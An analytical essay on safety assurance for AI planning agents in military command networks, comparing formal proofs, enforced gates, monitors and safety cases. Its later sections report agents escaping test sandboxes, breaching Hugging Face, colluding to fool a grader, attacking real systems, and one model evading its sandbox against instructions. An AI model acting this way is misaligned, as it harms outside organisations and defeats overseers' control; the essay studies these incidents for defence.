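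According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, programmes must assess hazards from autonomy, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons under the standard, which would therefore cover an AI planning agent. The agent's control category would depend on how officers treat its plans. It would only influence decisions if officers examined its plans and often rejected them, but the same software would come close to controlling the units if they approved its plans out of habit.

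The required analysis is also better suited to a gate than to a large model. A reviewer can compare each line of a gate's code with a requirement, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights, because no individual weight corresponds to a rule such as "do not task a gun". A programme trying to meet the standard's most demanding level therefore has a reason to put the safety-critical decision in a small piece of ordinary code.

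The standard only partly supports the case for enforced limits, however. It replaces the software failure probability with careful development, which does not itself limit anything. Littlewood and Strigini criticise a similar approach in IEC 61508, a civilian standard that requires stricter practices as software becomes more critical. They call the approach reasonable in principle but point out that good practice does not guarantee a reliable product, and that there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps.

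### Containment verification

A mathematical proof can give more assurance than careful development. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the agentic framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proofs do not cover the model itself.

The proof starts from the list of action types that the framework accepts and replaces the model with an oracle, an empty procedure that may return any action on the list, in any order. Software verifiers call this havoc. Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs, must establish that the safety rule holds whichever action the oracle returns. The proof does not depend on how a company trained the model, how capable it is or who controls it.

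The framework has two levels of description, and the abstract one is a simple state machine that keeps only what matters for safety. The machine receives an action and produces a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or a refusal with no effect. The safety rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before, the action, the event and the state after. Dafny proves that the machine starts in a permitted state and that no action can then make it break the rule.

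The concrete description follows the real program more closely. Dafny proves that every step in the concrete description corresponds to a step of the abstract machine with the same action and a matching event, and that the safety rule carries over. By induction, no sequence of actions in the concrete description can produce a forbidden event.

The theorem covers only the events in the concrete description, so its guarantee extends to the outside world only if every effect the agent can have passes through the verified software. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. They do not prove it, and whoever deploys the agent has to ensure it holds.

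They applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, through an interface with four types of action. They proved that an agent using it can read files only inside its assigned workspace, can call only approved tools, and cannot exceed a set number of steps. They believe this is the first deductive proof about an agentic framework. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per program path. That speed matters for a force that changes its software often, although a command network has many more than four types of action.

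The proof does not cover faults in the Python runtime, operating system or hardware, or effects that depend on timing or on several processes running at once. It also assumes that the small piece of code that turns the model's raw output into a typed action is correct. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can touch, to limit the damage from such faults.

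The proof also guarantees less when the list of permitted actions is broader. If the list includes "run any command", the agent can do whatever a command can do. The rule can cover only what the software can check about an action, and the software cannot check truthfulness. A verified gate could restrict a planning agent to its permitted types of order and still pass on an order based on a false report.

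Moon and Varshney also found that a correct proof can provide no protection. In some runs, they let the model that wrote the safety rule see the program's source code. When their template had no field for one of the program's sensitive effects, the model left the nearest field empty, which made the rule about that field true in every case. The proof passed, and so did all three automatic checks for weak specifications, so an assessor would have to notice that the rule never applied to anything.

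Littlewood and Strigini made the general form of this objection in 1993, when they wrote that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such figures, an assessor has no data to show how much confidence a proof deserves, and supporters of enforced limits have to rely on judgement where they wanted certainty.

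Moon and Varshney reply that this doubt concerns ordinary, deterministic code, so engineers can reduce it by working on that code, and it does not grow as models improve. This is the best reason to accept doubts about a proof over doubts about a model, but it is slightly weaker than they suggest, because a more capable agent may be better at finding a fault in the operating system the proof relies on.

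### Contracts that require a proof for each action

Containment verification suits rules that can be written in advance for every action. Some limits are harder to express that way. For example, a commander might want the planning agent to keep enough drones in reserve to cover a convoy, and whether a tasking leaves enough depends on what has already happened that day. A fixed list of permitted taskings would probably block many safe ones.

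*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a system in which the agent must justify each action. The parties write a contract, a formal statement of what must remain true throughout the task. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the contract will still hold. A program called the Airlock works out exactly what needs proving, checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. This division of work makes sense because finding a proof can take a long search, while checking one is mechanical.

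The proof must cover everything the agent cannot see. For each tool, a model lists every state the system might pass through while the tool runs, including those that result from something other than the tool. The agent must show that all of these later states satisfy the contract, for every possible starting state consistent with the information it has. The model must also allow at least one later state, because otherwise a call it did not cover would pass automatically, with no later states to check.

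In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family and may send the family's passport only to an approved consulate. An email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the agent tries to comply. The Airlock blocks the transfer because no valid proof exists for that recipient, and it does not need to recognise the email as an attack. Similarly, a planning agent that believed a forged report could not break its contract, but it could act on the report in any way the contract allowed.

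Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment for every agent, including a malicious one, under seven assumptions. Most concern the proof checker, the Airlock program and the accuracy of the tool models. The seventh, isolation, makes the result independent of the agent. It requires that the agent affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. The agent must not change the world or interfere with a running tool in any other way, such as through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs.

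Without isolation, an agent could delete messages while a tool was reading the same mailbox, and the engineers' model of that tool would no longer be accurate. They would then have to model the particular agent or allow for anything an agent might do, and allowing for anything might leave them unable to approve any call. With isolation, they can study each tool once, with no agent running, and apply the results to every agent. Engineers usually isolate an agent in a sandbox with no network route except, if the contract allows, to the company that runs the agent's model, while the credentials stay with the Airlock.

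Isolating an agent is harder in a network built to connect things, such as Agent Network, and Ciliberto and colleagues work out their method for only one agent under one contract. Isolation also constrains only the agent. An enemy can jam a drone or move a convoy without going through the Airlock, so the tool models have to allow for such changes. In a war, a model broad enough to be accurate might make it impossible to prove most useful actions safe.

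Ciliberto and colleagues do offer something a safety case needs. They arrange the assumptions in a tree and mark how the parties deal with each one: by proof, by a named party's responsibility, by a measure such as monitoring, or by accepting the risk. An officer who has to accept the case can then see which parts nobody has proved. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or at a reasonable cost. They also warn that a contract can omit something important. For example, a flight and a hotel can each meet the terms but have different dates.

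### The HACMS helicopter

Engineers have tested the same idea on a military aircraft, though without an AI agent. In 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to build vehicle software with mathematically proved security properties. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt key parts of the helicopter's software around seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers had proved that it keeps programs separate from one another.

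In 2015 DARPA gave a red team, a group of friendly attackers, six weeks with the helicopter. The team started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, which is more than a real enemy could expect, and tried to reach the flight controls. According to Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme, they could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. When the programme began, red teams could take over such vehicles without much difficulty.

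The result is encouraging because the attackers already controlled a component, and the barrier held regardless of how that component behaved. But one team working for six weeks is statistically a single trial without a breach, far too few to support a numerical bound. Confidence comes mainly from the proof, and the red team's failure is a check that engineers had not overlooked something obvious. The proof is also limited because, as Moon and Varshney note, seL4's guarantees exclude hardware faults.

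HACMS also addressed an easier problem than a command network poses. A helicopter's camera software never needs to command the rotors, so engineers could separate the two completely. A planning agent is useless unless it can influence units, so a limit on it must allow some orders and block others.

### A three-unit gate in the worked network

Suppose the force puts a gate in the order service that lets the planning agent task at most 3 units per human authorisation. The gate keeps a count, c, which resets to 0 each time an officer gives a new authorisation. When the agent asks to task k units, the gate checks whether c + k is at most 3. If it is, the gate passes the order on and adds k to c. Otherwise it sends nothing and leaves c unchanged.

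The proof takes the same form as containment verification. The count starts at 0, which is within the limit. If the count is within the limit before a request, it stays there afterwards, whatever k the agent chooses, because the gate either refuses the request or has already checked the new total. The count therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests.

If the interface accepted negative numbers, the agent could ask to task −5 units, bringing the count to −5, and then ask for 8. The gate would let all 8 through because the new count would be 3. A proof that the count never exceeds 3 would still be correct, but it would not reveal the fault. Only trying to prove that no more than 3 units are actually tasked would expose it.

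The force would also have to change the stations, which now pass each order they accept to all their units. Each order would have to name its units, and the stations would have to pass it only to those units. The authorisation must also come through a channel that the agent cannot use. If the agent could approve its own taskings through its account on the order service, it could reset the count at any time.

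With those changes, the gate lowers the expected number of units that act on a bad tasking, but it mainly limits the worst case. The figures below assume that an attacker knows about the gate and asks for three drones, which are more likely than guns to accept an order.

| Assumption about the links | Expected units without the gate | Expected units with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as first assumed | 2.8 | 0.6 |
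| Officers approve every bad plan | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Every link passes every bad order | 20 | 3 |

The first two rows depend on the estimates, but the last does not, because it sets every probability to 1. Whatever the true probabilities are, no more than 3 units can act under one authorisation, compared with 20 before. An assessor can therefore make this claim without measuring how often officers miss a bad plan or crews query a strange order. The claim also holds if the model changes, so the assessor would need to recheck the gate only if the gate, the stations or the routes between them changed.

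The cap applies to each authorisation, so an officer who approved seven bad plans could still set all 20 units moving. To enforce a daily limit, the gate would have to count across authorisations. The claim also assumes that every order from the agent passes through the order service, and a single forgotten link to the drone control station would invalidate the claim.

Like a blast-radius estimate, the gate counts units, not harm, so it would let three armed drones attack a friendly convoy. To prevent that, a command would need another rule the gate could check, such as a list of areas where no drone may attack, and would have to keep that list correct as its own forces moved.

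## The case for combining the two, and the case that neither is enough

The three-unit gate is useless if some forgotten link goes around it, but measuring the network might find that link. That suggests basing the safety claim on the enforced limit and using measurement to check that the limit is in place.

Measurement is easier here than on its own, because testers no longer have to estimate the probability of every link. They only have to look for an exception to the claim that at most three units can move. If a fourth unit moves, the claim is false, whatever the probabilities, but if none does, the testers have learned only that the routes they tried were closed.

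The testers should also ask crews to accept every false order during the exercise. If crews accepted only one in ten, as the gun crews do in the worked network, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 orders sent along an unguarded link would fail and the link would wrongly look closed.

The claim needs both a correct gate and a network with no way around it, so combining the two does not automatically raise confidence in it. An assessor who is 95% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 90% sure of the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that 95% confidence in a small, seven-part fragment of a safety case required 99.3% confidence in each part. They assumed that the parts were independent and that the claim needed all of them, and they suggest that several separate arguments for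 the same claim might do better.

### Bounded agents and the scores behind a limit

The separation between the roles of limits and estimates is less clear when the limit itself contains an estimate. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a limit for agents that pass work to other agents. A person starts a task and gives a first agent authority for it. That agent may hand part of the task to a second, which may use a third. Every tool call must pass through a gateway outside the models, which holds a signed record of what each agent may do.

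At each handover, the receiving agent gets only the permissions that both the giver's authority and its own role allow. The gateway also keeps a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an outside email, and no handover can remove items from that list. Each agent also has a budget for cumulative blast radius. The limit on that budget cannot rise along the chain, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against later ones.

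Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the set of resources that it may use and can still afford:

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βₘₐₓ(pᵢ) − βᵤₛₑ𝒹(pᵢ)}

Here pᵢ is the agent at position i in the chain, R(pᵢ) is the set of resources it has permission to use, blast(r) is a damage score between 0 and 1 for resource r, and the two β terms are the budget's ceiling and the amount already spent. The theorem is that BR(pᵢ) lies inside BR(pᵢ₋₁). A handover can remove permissions but not add them. The ceiling never rises and the amount spent never falls, so the remaining budget never grows, and any resource that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. An enemy who takes over the third agent can therefore reach only resources that the second could reach.

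The theorem allows the set to stay the same size. Muruaga's default setting multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover, but even then an agent loses a resource only if the resource's score is above the new remaining budget.

Engineers estimate the scores when they deploy the system. The default formula adds 0.4 times the share of people and systems affected, 0.4 times the difficulty of undoing the effect, and 0.2 times the sensitivity of the data. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database scores 0.88. The share affected is itself a blast-radius estimate, and the gateway enforces whatever number the engineers entered.

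Suppose that the planning agent in the worked network has a ceiling of 0.8 and hands drone scheduling to a second agent, whose ceiling is then 0.56. The drone control station flies 12 of the force's 20 units, so its share is 0.6. If engineers rate the difficulty of undoing its actions at 0.8 and the sensitivity at 0.5, it scores 0.24 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.66, and the second agent cannot use it. But if the station flew only six drones when the engineers scored it and six more joined later, the recorded score would be 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.54. The gateway would then let the second agent use the station and move all 12 drones, even though the theorem would still be true. A force that relied on this kind of limit would have to rescore its systems whenever units moved, whereas the three-unit gate counts the units in each order.

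Muruaga tested the gateway by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so the results do not depend on whether a model would fall for a trick. Across four simulated settings, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway and never with it. The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person granted approvals. In another set of tests, the gateway stopped all 544 attempted data thefts, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations.

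The gateway did much worse against single harmful actions of a permitted kind, 60.4% of which succeeded. A false strike order is one of these, since it is an ordinary action with the wrong target. The tests also used synthetic settings, and Muruaga designed both the defence and the attacks meant to adapt to it. Nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine.

### One measured channel and one that may be perfect

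A force could also use a measured safeguard and an enforced limit as separate barriers, so that a bad order takes effect only if both fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much confidence to place in such a pair. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system's target was to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and it has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

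It would be wrong to multiply the two systems' failure rates. Some demands are harder than others, so one that defeats the first system is more likely to defeat the second as well. Littlewood and Rushby get around this by using a different probability for the simple channel, the chance that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If A is the complex channel and B the simple one, the pair can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect:

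P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The result is an upper bound because an imperfect channel will still handle many demands correctly. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's perfection is a property of its design that does not vary from one demand to the next, so once both probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about whether B is perfect.

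In the worked network, A could be a monitoring program that screens the planning agent's taskings and misses 1% of the bad ones. B could be the gate, if assessors judge that it has a 5% chance of having any relevant fault. The chance that a bad order for more than three units gets past both is then at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, given their true values, whether the monitor misses this order is independent of whether the gate is imperfect. It does not assume that the monitor and the gate fail independently. However, assessors do not know the true values, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two will generally not be independent. An assessor who learned that the monitor was worse than expected might also have reason to doubt the gate. The figure of 0.0005 is justified only if the assessor's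 doubts about the monitor and the gate are unrelated.

The monitor and the gate would fail together if both relied on the same faulty map of the network. Suppose the engineers who built them used the same dependency model, and there is a 1% chance that it omits a route to the drone control station. An enemy who found that route could send every order along it, and neither safeguard would detect any of them. If this possibility accounts for the monitor's entire 1% chance of failure and is part of the gate's 5%, the chance that both fail is 1%. That is 20 times the 0.05% expected if the failures were independent, and the gate has not reduced the risk at all. A force could make a shared failure less likely by having testers map the network from live traffic without seeing the designers' map.

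Littlewood and Rushby mention a comparable weakness in aviation. Faulty software for filtering sensor data caused an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. That software had no independently designed backup, although Airbus used such backups in its flight controls.

The bound also applies only when one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues specify in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. A second AI model that checked the planning agent's work would be too complex to qualify.

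A command network also lacks the single safe state that a reactor has when shut down, because refusing an order may be unsafe. When either of two barriers can block an order, fewer bad orders get through, but probably fewer good ones do too. Wrongly blocking an order to defend a convoy could lead to as many deaths as letting a bad order pass.

### Evidence that continues after approval

Both barriers can change after an officer has approved the system, so some proposals would collect evidence for as long as the agent runs. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a running Control Quality Score for military agents. It combines six measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

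- how closely the agent's reading of its instructions matches what the operator meant
- how much its behaviour changes when the operator corrects it
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's assessment
- how much remains of a budget for irreversible actions
- how recently the agent and operator synchronised their information
- what fraction of a group of agents is responsive and behaving consistently

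The score is the lowest of the six, so good results on five cannot offset a bad one. The score then determines what the agents may do.

| Control Quality Score | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue the mission normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect themselves, with authorisation for each action |
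| Below 0.2 | Follow a predefined safe behaviour |

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds three of them false sensor data, their beliefs diverge from the operator's, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. Five minutes later the commander tells the drones to ignore the false target. One of them acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, and the score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander resets the drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86 by minute 45.

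Sahoo divides the effect of a correction by a target, but the target implied by the figures falls from about 1 at the start of the example to about 0.6 at minute 28. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level where the drones may only protect themselves. A commander would need to know who chose the target and why.

The score also relies partly on what agents report about their own beliefs, and an enemy who controlled an agent could make it report the beliefs the operator expects. Sahoo proposes occasionally sending harmless corrections that look like routine orders and checking whether the agent obeys. That would expose an agent that resists correction, but perhaps not a patient attacker. To use the score safely, a military command could tighten the three-unit limit when the score is low but never loosen it when the score is high.

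OpenAI has combined alignment work, containment and monitoring in a similar way for its own agents. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations missed. The company suspended access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sessions before restoring limited access. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models would stay paused until they met the new security standard.

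This experience supports continuous monitoring, since a safety case based on the earlier evaluations would have missed the failures. But OpenAI had to stop work while it fixed the problems, and a laboratory can do that far more easily than a headquarters in the middle of a campaign.

The Pentagon may also lack the people to run such a system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that on 1 May the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure or staff. They add that June's presidential memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but assigns no office or funding to it.

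### Borrowed safety language

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and emptied it of meaning, an objection that goes beyond how a safety case combines its evidence. They say a safety case should show that a system meets a risk threshold somebody else has already set, and they object that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to help set its targets. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in security means a staged attack on an organisation to test how well it detects and responds, but which AI companies use to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

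Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, trace the older approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No comparable limit exists for AI in command networks. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that familiar words may lead the officers who manage risk to approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

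The two-channel figure shows how this could happen. A failure chance of 0.0005, or 0.05%, falls within safety integrity level 3 on the scale engineers use for industrial safety systems, where level 4 is the strictest. An officer who saw "level 3" might assume that somebody had worked out how much risk reduction the hazard required. Nobody has done this for the planning agent, so there is no requirement to compare the figure with. If the monitor and the gate shared a wrong map, the true chance of failure would be 1%, on the border between levels 1 and 2.

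Supporters of a combined approach can accept much of this. The gate's claim names a system, a setting and a hazard, as traditional safety engineering requires. Feakins and colleagues also dislike how AI companies use safety cases, but they conclude that developers should use the method properly. The remaining disagreement is about what to do until societies agree on thresholds, which Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge may take years or decades. A supporter could argue that forces are fielding agents now, and that a limit of three units is better than none. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that fielding a system without an agreed threshold lets its developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

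The older tradition has also had failures. An RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but had become a paperwork exercise. The people who produced it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

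A combined case for an AI agent could fail in the same way if assessors who knew that the gate had a proof stopped looking for routes around it. Haddon-Cave proposed reforming safety cases into shorter "risk cases" that the people responsible for an aircraft would write and understand themselves. Supporters of measurement also reply that a live test is harder to reduce to paperwork than a written argument, because observers can see whether a fourth drone moves, but this holds only if somebody keeps running the test.

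### A legal minimum for human decisions

Others would put the safeguard into law. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay. ARI also wants AI systems to pass a certification before the department awards a contract, with their known failure modes documented.

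ARI is concerned that a person who supervises a fast system may only confirm its decisions. It cites the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. After the first such incident, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. In a later one, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The Army's precaution failed because one command undid it and the director either did not know that or forgot.

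Five seconds would be too short by ARI's own account. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people need about three seconds to grasp a situation even minimally and keep improving until about seven. But it also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot incidents, cannot process a recommendation and override it. ARI calls the rule a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

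Supporters of enforced limits can object that the rule would not apply to the planning agent, because an officer already approves its plans. Five seconds would also do little to help an officer judge a plan for 20 units. Engineers could instead build a longer minimum review time into the three-unit gate. If that halved the share of bad plans that officers approve, the expected number of units acting on a bad tasking would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

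ARI's side has two good answers. The cap limits how many units act but not what they attack, and the department that installs the gate can also change it. Hegseth's waiver board could presumably waive a unit cap that no statute required. It could not waive an act of Congress, although ARI's version of the act would still let a commander waive the requirement after telling Congress.

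## Whether enforced limits hold in practice and what they cost

Nobody has published a test of a gate inside a military command network. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies' own security tests. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each entered real organisations' computer systems from test environments that their testers believed were closed. All three companies were measuring how well their models could break into computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that protect their ordinary customers. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an everyday agent misbehaves, but better evidence of whether limits hold, because the agents were skilled, persistent and instructed to break into something.

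How much an incident counts against enforced limits depends on how engineers established the limit. They can prove a limit by showing mathematically that a mechanism refuses every forbidden action. They can configure one by setting up firewalls, accounts and permissions to block forbidden actions, which works as long as the settings are right and the underlying software has no flaw an attacker can use. They can also just state one by telling the agent what it may do or what its surroundings allow, but a stated limit is not enforced, because nothing stops an agent that ignores it.

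### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Because many tasks require agents to install software, the sandboxes shared one internal service, a package store that could fetch packages from the internet for them.

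According to OpenAI, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that store on 8 July and reached the public internet through it. They then combined credentials they found online with further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By 19 July, other agents had administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research network.

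Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had to rely on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They did not check OpenAI's own account.

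The agents defeated the configured limit on internet access, and the separation between agents was even weaker. METR found that the store was not designed to keep its users apart, and that an agent could leave messages there using only the permissions it needed to install packages. OpenAI had relied on a barrier that did not exist at that point in the network. The store was therefore an undeclared channel, which a dependency model can easily omit.

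The messages also matter for any limit that applies to one agent at a time. If the force in the worked network ran seven planning agents, each separately authorised to task three units, together they could task all 20. To prevent that, a gate would have to count across agents as well as across requests.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the security team blocked the route it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those leading the July response did not know the significance of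 the agents' messages. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Repairing a configured limit therefore supported little more than a claim about the flaw OpenAI had fixed. OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough because the systems around it keep changing. It recommends continuously using AI agents to attack one's own limits.

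Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) went further and reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. That is a fair judgement of configured limits like OpenAI's, but the July incident did not test a limit that had been proved to hold. A proof would not be sufficient either, because it assumes that every effect passes through the gate, and an unknown flaw in a neighbouring service could easily break that assumption.

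### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by an outside company, Irregular, in which the prompt said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Because Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other, the connection was open, so there was no isolation for the models to defeat.

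| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and a security company's database | The public package registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | The model recognised the company as real in all four runs and did not stop for that reason |
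| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems, in January 2026 | Anthropic has not yet studied it in the same depth |

Anthropic's first review missed the January incident. The review covered 141,006 test runs and relied on an AI-driven search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million in a first pass for closer reading, and found nothing else as severe.

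The first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An assessor relying on that rate would have called the test environment very safe, although the limit was missing in every affected environment. An open path that no agent uses causes no harm, so someone has to try the path to find out whether it is closed. Anthropic accepted in July that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem.

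Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

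This revision strengthens the argument for enforced limits. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the models' judgement was an unreliable substitute for isolation.

The Mythos 5 incident also weakens the form of the combined approach in which a monitor reads the planning agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads the planning agent's reasoning would likewise not be independent of the agent. The two-channel calculation for the worked network gave the monitor a 1% chance of missing a bad order, and an agent with persuasive reasoning could raise that figure without the assessors noticing. Anthropic's live monitors,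 which can block an action before it happens, did catch these behaviours reliably in tests.

### Google's Gemini

The public evidence on Google is thinner. Raftari (2026) compares the three companies' cases in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. He found no public technical report on Google's, so he relies on statements that Reuters and the Guardian reported in September. In May, Google's Gemini entered the protected systems of three real organisations during tests that Irregular ran. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. As with Anthropic, the reports describe an environment that was meant to be closed but had internet access, so the limit appears to have been absent.

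Google said that Gemini had treated the sites as part of the test, that it stopped in all three cases, and that the organisations had been told. But Gemini stopped only after gaining access. In a command network, a drone may already be moving by the time an agent detects its mistake.

The Google and Anthropic incidents involved the same contractor, though Raftari cautions that the public record does not establish that they had the same technical cause. A military command that bought test ranges or gates for several agents from one supplier would face a similar risk, since one misunderstanding could remove the same limit from all of them.

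### Limits stated in words

The Anthropic prompts falsely described the environment as having no internet, which may have been worse than not mentioning internet access. They also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models could then treat every real system they found as part of the exercise. Similarly, a planning agent told that it was in a training exercise might draft taskings it would otherwise question, and units could act on them if the order service were live.

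Clear instructions can also fail, and in one case a sandbox failed in the same run. OpenAI told a model built for long tasks to post the results of one experiment only to an internal chat channel. The project's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

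Even so, instructions and context can change how often an agent misbehaves. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial product could cut its tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Opus 4.7 also continued its attack much less often when Anthropic replayed the incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

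Suppose the three-unit limit existed only as a sentence in the planning agent's prompt, and that sentence cut bad taskings from one in 100 to one in 10,000. An agent that drafts 50 taskings a day would then produce a bad one about every 200 days instead of every two. That is a large benefit, but a bad tasking could still move all 20 units, because the prompt makes failures less likely without restricting how many units the agent can command. An enemy who had taken over the agent's account could also ignore the limit.

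### Nuclear weapon locks

Armed forces have enforced limits on authority for more than 60 years. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher command controls. The people who hold the weapon therefore cannot grant themselves the authority to use it, and a gate would limit the planning agent in the same way.

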